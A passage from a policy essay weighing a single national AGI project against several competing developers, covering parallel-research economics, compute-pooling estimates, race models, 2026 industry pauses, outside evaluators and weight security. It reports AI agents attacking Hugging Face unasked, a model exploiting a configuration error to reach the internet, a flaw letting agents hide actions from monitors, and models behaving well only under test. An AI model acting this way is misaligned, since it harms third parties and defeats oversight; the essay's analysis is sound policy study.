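| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

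Nelson had compared only plans that build every prototype at once, so Scherer added one in which the Air Force tests a single design and starts another only if the first is poor. This plan costs the least and takes the longest. It is the best choice if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. If delay costs more, building several prototypes at once is better.

Scherer gets similar results in larger examples. The more a success is worth, the more attempts a funder should run side by side. Running them in two rounds is usually better than running them all at once, because an early success makes the second round unnecessary, but third and fourth rounds add little. Working in rounds also makes more sense when later teams can learn from earlier failures.

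Nelson's and Scherer's calculations weaken the argument that a single AGI project is needed because every month counts. In those calculations, a funder who values each month highly should pay for more parallel attempts, as long as each one is cheap enough.

### The odds that at least one attempt works

If *n* independent attempts each have a probability *p* of success, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2, that is 67 percent for five attempts and 89 percent for ten.

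Each extra attempt adds less than the one before. The second raises the probability of success by 16 percentage points, but the sixth adds less than 7. According to Lenfle, the RAND researchers thought the benefit fell quickly after three or four attempts.

If five teams each have an independent 20 percent chance of success, a single project with all their resources would need a 67 percent chance to match the odds that at least one of them succeeds. Pooling is better if five times the resources raise one project's chance from 20 percent to 70 percent, and much worse if they raise it only to 40 percent. Much of the disagreement about consolidation is about how strongly success depends on the size of one attempt, which nobody has measured for AGI.

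### When every team makes the same bet

The formula exaggerates the value of parallel attempts if the teams could all fail for the same reason. Suppose every attempt relies on the same premise, which is true with probability *s*. If the premise is true, each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*; if it is false, they all fail. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then *s*[1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ].

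With *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, each team still has a 20 percent chance of success on its own. But the chance that at least one of five teams succeeds falls from 67 to 46 percent, and for ten teams it falls from 89 to 50 percent. Adding more teams cannot raise it above 50 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the premise is false.

The leading AI companies are in roughly this position. They differ in their data, training methods and products, but they all scale up similar models. If scaling is not enough to reach AGI, five such companies protect a country little more than one would. A merged project that scaled up the same kind of model would face the same 50 percent ceiling, so the companies' shared reliance on scaling is not a reason to merge them either.

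In this example, a sixth similar company raises the chance of success from 46.1 to 47.7 percent. A team with an unrelated approach would add as much with only a 3 percent chance of success. This is a strong argument for funding different approaches, such as the alternatives to the transformer that Chessen and Martell want the government to fund.

Theory also suggests that rivals will choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, model two competing research teams choosing among projects, where more unusual projects cost more. The public benefits only from the better of the two results, and the winner takes the whole reward. If one team moves to a more unusual project, the other becomes more likely to succeed when the first fails. This benefits the public but not the first team, so both teams choose projects that are more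 alike than they should be. The same conclusion holds when both teams can earn something, as long as a lone winner earns enough more.

Frontier AI doesn't fit the model exactly, since several companies make money from similar products at the same time. If anything, that gives them less reason to be different. Dasgupta and Maskin also find that competitors spend more on being first than is good for society. People who want to beat China might see that extra spending as a reason to keep the companies competing.

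With or without a merger, a government could add variety by paying outside teams to try neglected approaches or by assigning some of a national project's staff to them. But Scherer warns that one organization running several attempts may favor the same broad technical approach in all of them.

### How many serious attempts can a budget buy?

If one serious attempt costs *M*, a budget of *B* pays for at most *B*/*M* of them. A funder who splits the money evenly among more projects than that funds no serious attempt. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that a single project is best when the advantages of size outweigh the benefits of variety.

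In Nelson's example, a second prototype saves the Air Force an average of 7.2 months and $12 million in later development costs. If a month is worth $1 million, the second prototype is worth building at any price up to $19.2 million. If it costs $30 million, the Air Force would do better to build only one prototype and accept the risk.

In AI research, early experiments are cheap and full-scale training runs are extremely expensive. Scaled to today's economy, the Manhattan Project's peak budget would be $122 billion a year, according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). That would pay for one frontier run a year if each cost $100 billion. Much smaller sums would pay for dozens of teams to try new designs in models a thousand times smaller. Nelson's advice would therefore be to spread the money across teams while ideas are cheap to test, then concentrate it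 on the full-scale runs. However, a small model is a poorer guide to a large one than a prototype is to a finished plane, so some uncertainty remains when the expensive stage begins.

The cost of a frontier training run keeps rising, but more developers can soon afford any fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. The trend at the time implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027, from fewer than 30 developers because some companies make several. If AGI needs some fixed amount of training compute, dividing the chips among several companies delays it but doesn't prevent it. Pooling is essential only if that amount is more than any one company could ever finance.

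Rising costs may limit the field to a few developers, but not necessarily to one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit.

### How much time would pooling save?

The time saved by merging can be estimated from *m*, the number of equal companies that merge, and *g*, the factor by which each company's compute grows in a year. A company that didn't merge would take *t* years to reach the compute the merged project has today, where *g*ᵗ = *m*. Solving for *t* gives ln *m* / ln *g*.

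With three companies and fivefold annual growth, *t* is ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years, or about eight months, which is how long each company would take to triple its compute on its own. The merged project gets this head start only once. After that, its compute grows only as fast as it can buy chips.

Fivefold growth a year seems slightly high. Berg and Ho use an earlier Epoch study's estimate of fourfold growth a year. Their figures for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Grok-3 (February 2025) imply about 4.6-fold growth a year. Neither estimate covers the period after early 2025, so the table gives the months saved for a range of growth rates.

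| Yearly growth | Two equal companies merge | Three merge | Leader's compute rises 4.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 12.0 months | 16.4 months |
| 4-fold | 6.0 months | 9.5 months | 13.0 months |
| 5-fold | 5.2 months | 8.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 15-fold, including better methods | 3.1 months | 4.9 months | 6.7 months |

The last column uses Berg and Ho's estimate that consolidation would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute. They conclude that this would bring scaling forward by about a year, which agrees well with the formula.

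The last row includes progress from better methods. If each year compute grows fivefold and better methods triple what researchers get from each chip, the companies' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so they would make up for the merger's extra chips much sooner.

A government could also add money. Berg and Ho estimate that NASA's spending peaked during the Apollo program at 0.8 percent of American output, or about $244 billion a year today. That is twice the share Chessen and Martell give for Apollo, because it is a peak rather than an average. If one project had that much money and the country's AI chips, the United States could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 500 times the compute used for Grok-3 and about two years ahead of the trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho think government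 help could make that possible.

By their figures, merging accounts for only about half of the two years. The rest comes from money and help with power supply, which the government could in principle give to several companies.

### What could cancel the gain

The eight-month figure assumes that merging takes no time. If the merger stalls the leading company's work for four months, half the gain is lost. A merger would involve disputes over the president's powers, compensation for the owners, security checks on staff and an argument about whose training methods to use. The companies could keep training models while the lawyers worked, so the loss might be smaller than the delay. But the engineers who would have to plan the merged project also run the current training.

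The chips are also hard to combine. They are in data centers all over the country, and Berg and Ho note that about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024 was Google's own chips, which need different software from Nvidia's. A merged project would have to train one model across distant sites, which is technically difficult, or build one huge site. If a single training run could use only two-thirds of the combined chips of three equal companies, the gain would fall from eight months to about five.

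A merged project might grow or learn more slowly than separate companies, and Forethought expects it to have more bureaucracy and possibly less innovation. If its compute grew fourfold a year while the separate companies' would have grown fivefold, it would stay ahead for almost five years. With threefold growth, the lead would last about two years. Pooling therefore looks better to people who expect AGI within a few years than to those who expect it in ten.

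Extra compute is only useful if researchers can turn it into better models. Berg and Ho point out that developers run smaller tests before scaling up, and that those tests take time however many chips are available. They suggest this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A project that tried to increase compute by three orders of magnitude in two years would presumably have more of these problems than companies scaling at the usual rate.

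The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only the largest training run. Much of a company's compute goes to experiments that help researchers decide what to train. Suppose three companies each run 100 experiments a year, and 40 of those are the same at all three because each company keeps its work secret. Together they run 220 different experiments, but each company sees the results of only 100. A merged project could run 300 different experiments and share the results with all its researchers. If that made its methods improve faster every year, the head start would keep growing instead of being a one-time gain.

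It is hard to say how much faster a pooled project would be. Researchers usually try their best ideas first, so 300 experiments don't produce three times the progress of 100. Separate companies also learn from each other through publications, products and staff who change jobs. Even the news that something works can help them. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a historical estimate that in 1947 about 25 organizations could have built a transistor as soon as they knew it was possible.

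Rivals might also copy the merger. If China pooled its own companies, the American lead would change only by the difference between the two countries' gains. With fivefold growth in both countries, three equal American companies and four equal Chinese ones, the mergers would shorten the American lead by about two months. With two equal Chinese companies, they would lengthen it by about three months. Forethought also mentions that China might try to slow a central American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from.

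On these numbers, pooling would probably make a country faster for a few years if the project were well run and scaling were the right approach. But it would save only months, which an ordinary government delay could erase.

### Parallel routes inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the best-known consolidated project, pursued several approaches at once. In October 1942 Leslie Groves, the general in charge, asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate the material needed for a bomb, and they said to within a factor of ten. Groves later wrote that he felt like a caterer who had to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Lenfle describes how Groves and the scientists advising him chose to pursue these approaches in parallel and to build factories before the research was finished.

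An atomic bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate, or plutonium, which had to be made in reactors that didn't exist yet. According to Scherer, in May 1942 the government was supporting five ways of producing these materials and expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He had good reason to worry, because one of the two methods that looked best in December 1941, separating uranium in centrifuges, proved unworkable, and officials cancelled the plant less than a year later.

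By the spring of 1944 the Manhattan Project was close to failure. None of its uranium plants was enriching the metal enough. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had a workable uranium design, a "gun" that fired one piece of metal into another. But tests of plutonium from the first reactors showed that its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as in earlier samples. In a plutonium gun, the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle.

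The managers recovered by changing the portfolio. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested using thermal diffusion, a separation method that the project had rejected at the start but the Navy had kept working on. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. The copies produced only slightly enriched uranium, so the managers fed it into the other two kinds of plant for further enrichment. Lenfle thinks combining the three methods very probably saved the uranium route.

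Oppenheimer turned to implosion for the plutonium bomb. Implosion uses explosives to squeeze a ball of metal from all sides, and a small group had been studying it as a backup. He reorganized the whole laboratory around it in two weeks. He also closed down the plutonium gun work, but made sure he could restart it within a month if the measurements were wrong. The team tested an implosion bomb on July 16, 1945. About three weeks later, the United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

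Lenfle argues that economists such as Nelson gave an incomplete account of parallel research by describing it as a race in which the funder picks a winner. Groves and Oppenheimer also added methods, combined them and moved people between them. This required leaders who could see the whole project and had the authority to change it.

The ability to reassign staff and see every result is a better argument for a single organization than the formula for pooling chips. Google can't reassign OpenAI's engineers when its own approach stalls, and neither company knows all of the other's results. An ARPA program manager sees every team's work and can move money between teams, but usually can't merge them or take over their staff.

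How much of this would carry over to AI depends on how easily different teams' results can be combined. The uranium plants could feed one another because they all made the same product at different purities. In AI, a team can often add another team's method for cleaning data or checking answers directly to its own training process. Two models with different designs are harder to combine, so a project might have to choose one or pay to finish both.

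The Manhattan Project is also a single case, and people remember it because it worked. It had the president's full support and almost unlimited resources. DARPA's Strategic Computing program had a central plan too, but it missed its main goal.

Big government projects do not necessarily run parallel routes either. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) compares the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the Navy's program for submarine-launched missiles. It finds that the managers of Polaris concentrated on controlling the design process, while Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, explored different solutions at the same time.

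Today's managers may be more comfortable with the Polaris approach. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper, co-written by Lenfle, reporting that experienced managers in the researchers' seminars disliked hearing how the project had really worked, because it broke the rule that each phase should finish before the next begins. An AGI project under such managers could have the Manhattan Project's name and budget but pursue only one approach.

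### Wartime contracts and Operation Warp Speed

Much of the other American military research of the Second World War had a central sponsor but was done by many organizations. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies and built few laboratories of its own. Its contractors worked on radar, on fuses that set off shells near their targets, and on medicine. The office also managed atomic research until the Army took over.

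His contractors also ran parallel routes. For penicillin, some teams grew the mold in ever larger tanks, while others tried to make the drug chemically. The chemists didn't find a practical method during the war, but the tanks were supplying Allied troops by the Normandy landings in 1944. Some of the work was still quite concentrated. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received more money than any other contractor, largely for one large radar laboratory.

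Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop COVID-19 vaccines, is a more recent example. Starting in May 2020, the government backed six main vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies, so that four would remain if one technology proved flawed. The government also paid for factories and doses before the trials had finished, much as Groves had built plants before the research was done. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech took no development money from the program but accepted a large advance order.

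The first two Covid-19 vaccines authorized in the US, in December 2020, both used messenger RNA, which no approved vaccine had used before. Johnson & Johnson's, based on a modified virus, followed in February 2021. Sanofi, one of the world's largest vaccine companies, was working with GSK on a vaccine that used a more established method, but had to repeat early trials after a dosing problem. A cautious government that could choose only one candidate might well have picked Sanofi's.

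Even in this portfolio, all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognize the same part of the virus, its spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed. Scientists had good evidence for this target from work on related viruses, so the shared risk was reasonable, but the evidence that scaling up today's models leads to AGI is less settled.

Warp Speed also had an easier problem than an AGI program would. Each vaccine candidate cost very little compared with the damage the pandemic was doing every month, and Nelson and Scherer recommend many parallel attempts in that situation. Regulators could check within months whether a vaccine worked, and the government was ready to buy it. A government backing six frontier AI developers would pay far more for each and might not know which one had succeeded.

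### The price of variety in a pooled project

A consolidated AGI project could run several approaches itself, as Groves did, but it would then have to divide its compute. If it merged three equal companies and gave three internal teams equal shares of the compute, its largest training run would be no bigger than any one company's was before, and the eight months would disappear. The teams could still share results and staff, which might help.

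A smaller reserve would delay the main run much less. If the project reserved a fraction *f* of its chips for other approaches, its main run would reach a given size ln[1/(1 − *f*)] / ln *g* years later. With fivefold annual growth, reserving 30 percent would delay the main run by less than three months, and reserving 10 percent would delay it by about 24 days. A tenth of three companies' compute is almost a third of what one of them has now. That is far more than any public program currently devotes to research on alternatives, and probably enough to test several of them at a scale that gives informative results.

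## Does spreading the work make AI development safer?

The main safety argument for consolidation is that a project with no domestic rival could use the months it gained by pooling resources to run safety tests and make repairs, which companies racing each other may skip. Opponents reply that competitors also push one another to behave better, and that a government can slow several companies without merging them.

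### A race that punishes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the danger when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

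A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know how capable either of them is, and both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But if only one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut too. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where the added risk of disaster from a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. At that level, the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time, and each team expects only 0.25. Both would do better if they could agree on complete safety and verify that the other complied.

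If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. With *n* teams, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

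| Setting | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| µ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The risk is lower when enmity between teams is lower and when µ is larger, meaning that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Going from two teams to five raises the risk or leaves it at zero, except when µ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability. In that case the risk falls, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

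Armstrong and colleagues find that AI development is safest when teams don't know where they stand relative to one another. When every team does know, the leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind. They suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or joining forces, and steering research toward approaches where taking risks gives little advantage. They also favor fewer teams in most situations, and think encouraging mergers is the best way to get there.

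### What the model leaves out

The formulas apply only when there are at least two teams. A lone team has no rivals, so in this model it would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. Real projects also cut corners to meet deadlines, save money or please politicians.

Unlike AI companies, the teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Rivalry may have made OpenAI hurry, but its managers didn't choose the attack. A single project could make the same mistake if it understood its systems no better.

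A merger could also raise enmity. When no team knows any team's capability, the risk depends on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*). Four companies with an enmity of 0.5 therefore face the same risk as two national projects with an enmity of 1. If µ = 1, that risk is 50 percent. Consolidation could cancel the benefit of having fewer teams if it turned a commercial rivalry into a contest between the United States and China.

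The model understates the risk of a distributed approach because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a company in fifth place could build a dangerous system too. If each of five projects had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Running vaccine projects in parallel raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but if a single AI failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, running AI projects in parallel raises the chance of that too. The companies use similar methods and would share many flaws, so the true figure would probably be lower than 23 percent, but still higher than for one equally careful project.

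Nobody can measure µ or *e* for AI companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model does show how each team can want more caution but be unable to adopt it alone without falling behind.

### Rules instead of a merger

Forethought agrees that a single Western project would probably reduce racing between companies, but doubts that it would reduce it by much. Teams inside the project might still race each other. Separate companies also have some reasons to be careful. They can look for flaws in a competitor's system, publish safety research to seem responsible, and sell safer products to customers who want them. Safety helps sales only if customers can tell which product is safer. A business will notice an AI agent that deletes its files, but not one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

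The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A country with a bigger lead has more room to slow down later, so a merger that sped up American work might eventually allow more caution, unless China pooled its own companies too. Forethought adds that leaders who justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it harder to stop when stopping mattered most.

Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would intensify the race with China, and that regulation could deal with much of the racing between Western companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a law requiring every domestic team to choose complete safety would work as well as a merger if officials could check that the teams obeyed. Forethought calls its paper a rough note and is very unsure of the conclusion. Its argument also depends on a government being willing to pass such a law.

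### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for the industry to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI systems had become much more useful for building their own successors, and that he feared a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also wrote that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

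OpenAI paused training of its most capable models the same month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI announced this on October 23, a day after two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, described flaws from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified the fixes.

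Anthropic's delay was more unusual because no incident forced it. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

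A six-week delay isn't trivial in this industry, since a rival whose compute grows fivefold a year adds about 20 percent in that time. Investors didn't seem to mind, though. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. But the announcement also said that Anthropic was using its own model to replace software it had bought from others, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise.

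Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would include a similar wait, and suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait is therefore less than a quarter of the minimum its chief executive suggests for everyone. Anthropic calls its steps experiments and may want to start small, but the gap is what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict for a team that wants more safety and still has rivals.

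### Who followed whom

The companies did influence one another. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same that day. Days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which links to posts on the subject by the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well. More than 100 signatories say that evaluators should have no significant other business with the companies, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control.

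Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is a chief executive's account of his own strategy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race for superintelligence. He worries too that job candidates will name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear.

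The companies found it easier to copy a promise about evaluators than to copy a delay. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent accidents during training or internal use, where the OpenAI incidents happened.

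Companies have also coordinated through the government. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A shared limit on the pace of development would be harder to arrange. Amodei notes that some coordination between companies is "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A consolidated project would avoid that problem.

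Amodei himself says that self-regulation isn't enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes the law he wants, which would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess risks whenever they start training or internally using a new frontier model, not only when they release one. A qualified agency could block training or use of a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but hasn't proposed numerical thresholds.

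Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and argues that Amodei's warnings are a reason to give companies like his less power. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Their ban and Amodei's proposed law would both apply to separate companies, so neither requires a merger.

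Existing law can also be enforced against separate companies. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A state would find it much harder to sue a federal AGI project.

Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Competition didn't stop two leading companies from slowing down, and a competitor's accident helped persuade one of them to do it. But both delays lasted only weeks, each company set its own terms, and the one that announced the longer delay asked for a law.

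### Paying for research that helps everyone

Safety research is a public good when anyone can use the results. Suppose a method for catching deceptive models costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five companies $4 million. No company would pay for it alone, although together they would save $20 million. A merged company would pay for it, which is a point in favor of consolidation. But people outside the industry would get most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster, so even a merged company would probably spend too little on safety. A public funder can pay for the method whether or not the companies merge.

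The Alignment Project is Britain's main attempt to do this through many small grants. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. It offers researchers up to £1 million each and, in some cases, computing time. In February 2026 the government put the total at about £27 million and announced roughly 60 projects in eight countries, an average of at most about £450,000 per project.

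Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers, so rivals already pay into a common fund for research they can all use. Companies might contribute far more if a law required it.

The Alignment Project funds a wider range of research than ARIA's Safeguarded AI, which has twice the budget but concentrates on mathematical proof. Its grants can pay for theory, experiments on small models, and specialists in fields such as economics or cryptography who might never join an AI company. The first projects have been running for less than a year, so it is too early to judge the program by its results.

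These sums are small compared with what the companies can spend. If each of the 100 or more people Anthropic is moving to safety work costs it $500,000 a year, that move alone is worth at least $50 million a year. That is more than the Alignment Project's whole budget, although some of Anthropic's work will help only Anthropic.

### What outsiders can't see

A grant doesn't let a researcher examine a frontier company's training data, earlier versions of its models, or records of what agents did inside the company. The research model that reached the internet in September was in OpenAI's systems, so outsiders could not have discovered the problem by testing products on sale.

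Even invited researchers struggle if they have too little time. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

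Evaluators placed inside a company for months should do better. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members can use nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

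OpenAI followed a month later with four organizations and tighter limits. The most detailed plan is in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six evaluators will spend four months checking, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers' controls. This requires training data and versions of the model saved during training, and OpenAI has agreed to provide selected examples of both.

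| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and possibly the company's monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

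OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to freely. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can also tell readers how the restrictions affected its conclusions, so they will at least know what it could not check.

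Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organizations can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz praises the choice of organizations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and thinks the program may well satisfy the White House accord, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

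Having several developers helped here. METR had already reviewed misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so it can compare companies. Critics can also compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's. The drawback is that skilled evaluators are scarce, and each extra developer needs its own team of them.

A secret national project could in principle give a single team of evaluators with security clearances better access than either company offers. If it gave them worse access, the public might never find out, and the evaluators would have no other American developer's terms to point to.

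## Does spreading the work make theft and proliferation easier?

Adding developers gives thieves more targets, and using outside evaluators increases the number of people who could leak information. Supporters of a consolidated project therefore argue that one heavily guarded site would be safer than five ordinary ones. Whether they are right depends partly on how much harder a rival state would try to steal from the single site.

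### What there is to steal

Weights are the most obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on them because they hold the results of a company's spending on data, chips and research. A thief who has them needs little more than the model's basic design and enough chips to run it. But weights are easier to guard than other secrets, because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which are hard to move unnoticed, and most employees can use a model without being able to copy it.

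Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make models better or cheaper, are much harder to contain than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) points out that some take only a few sentences to explain and could leak over the phone or at a party. A thief needs chips and engineers to use a stolen training method, but can then use it to improve every model they build, whereas stolen weights give them only one model.

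Companies can't download chips, but they can smuggle them or rent them abroad. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios says the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that it smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. A foreign agency can also bribe or threaten staff, or get its own candidate hired.

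### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines its levels by the attackers that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources | Some of the defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic encryption |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
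| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading spy agencies in a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | Storage with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

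RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many of these are independent of each other, so even excellent software security won't stop a bribed employee. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was impossible at the time and would probably require help from the national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought level 3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no defense would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

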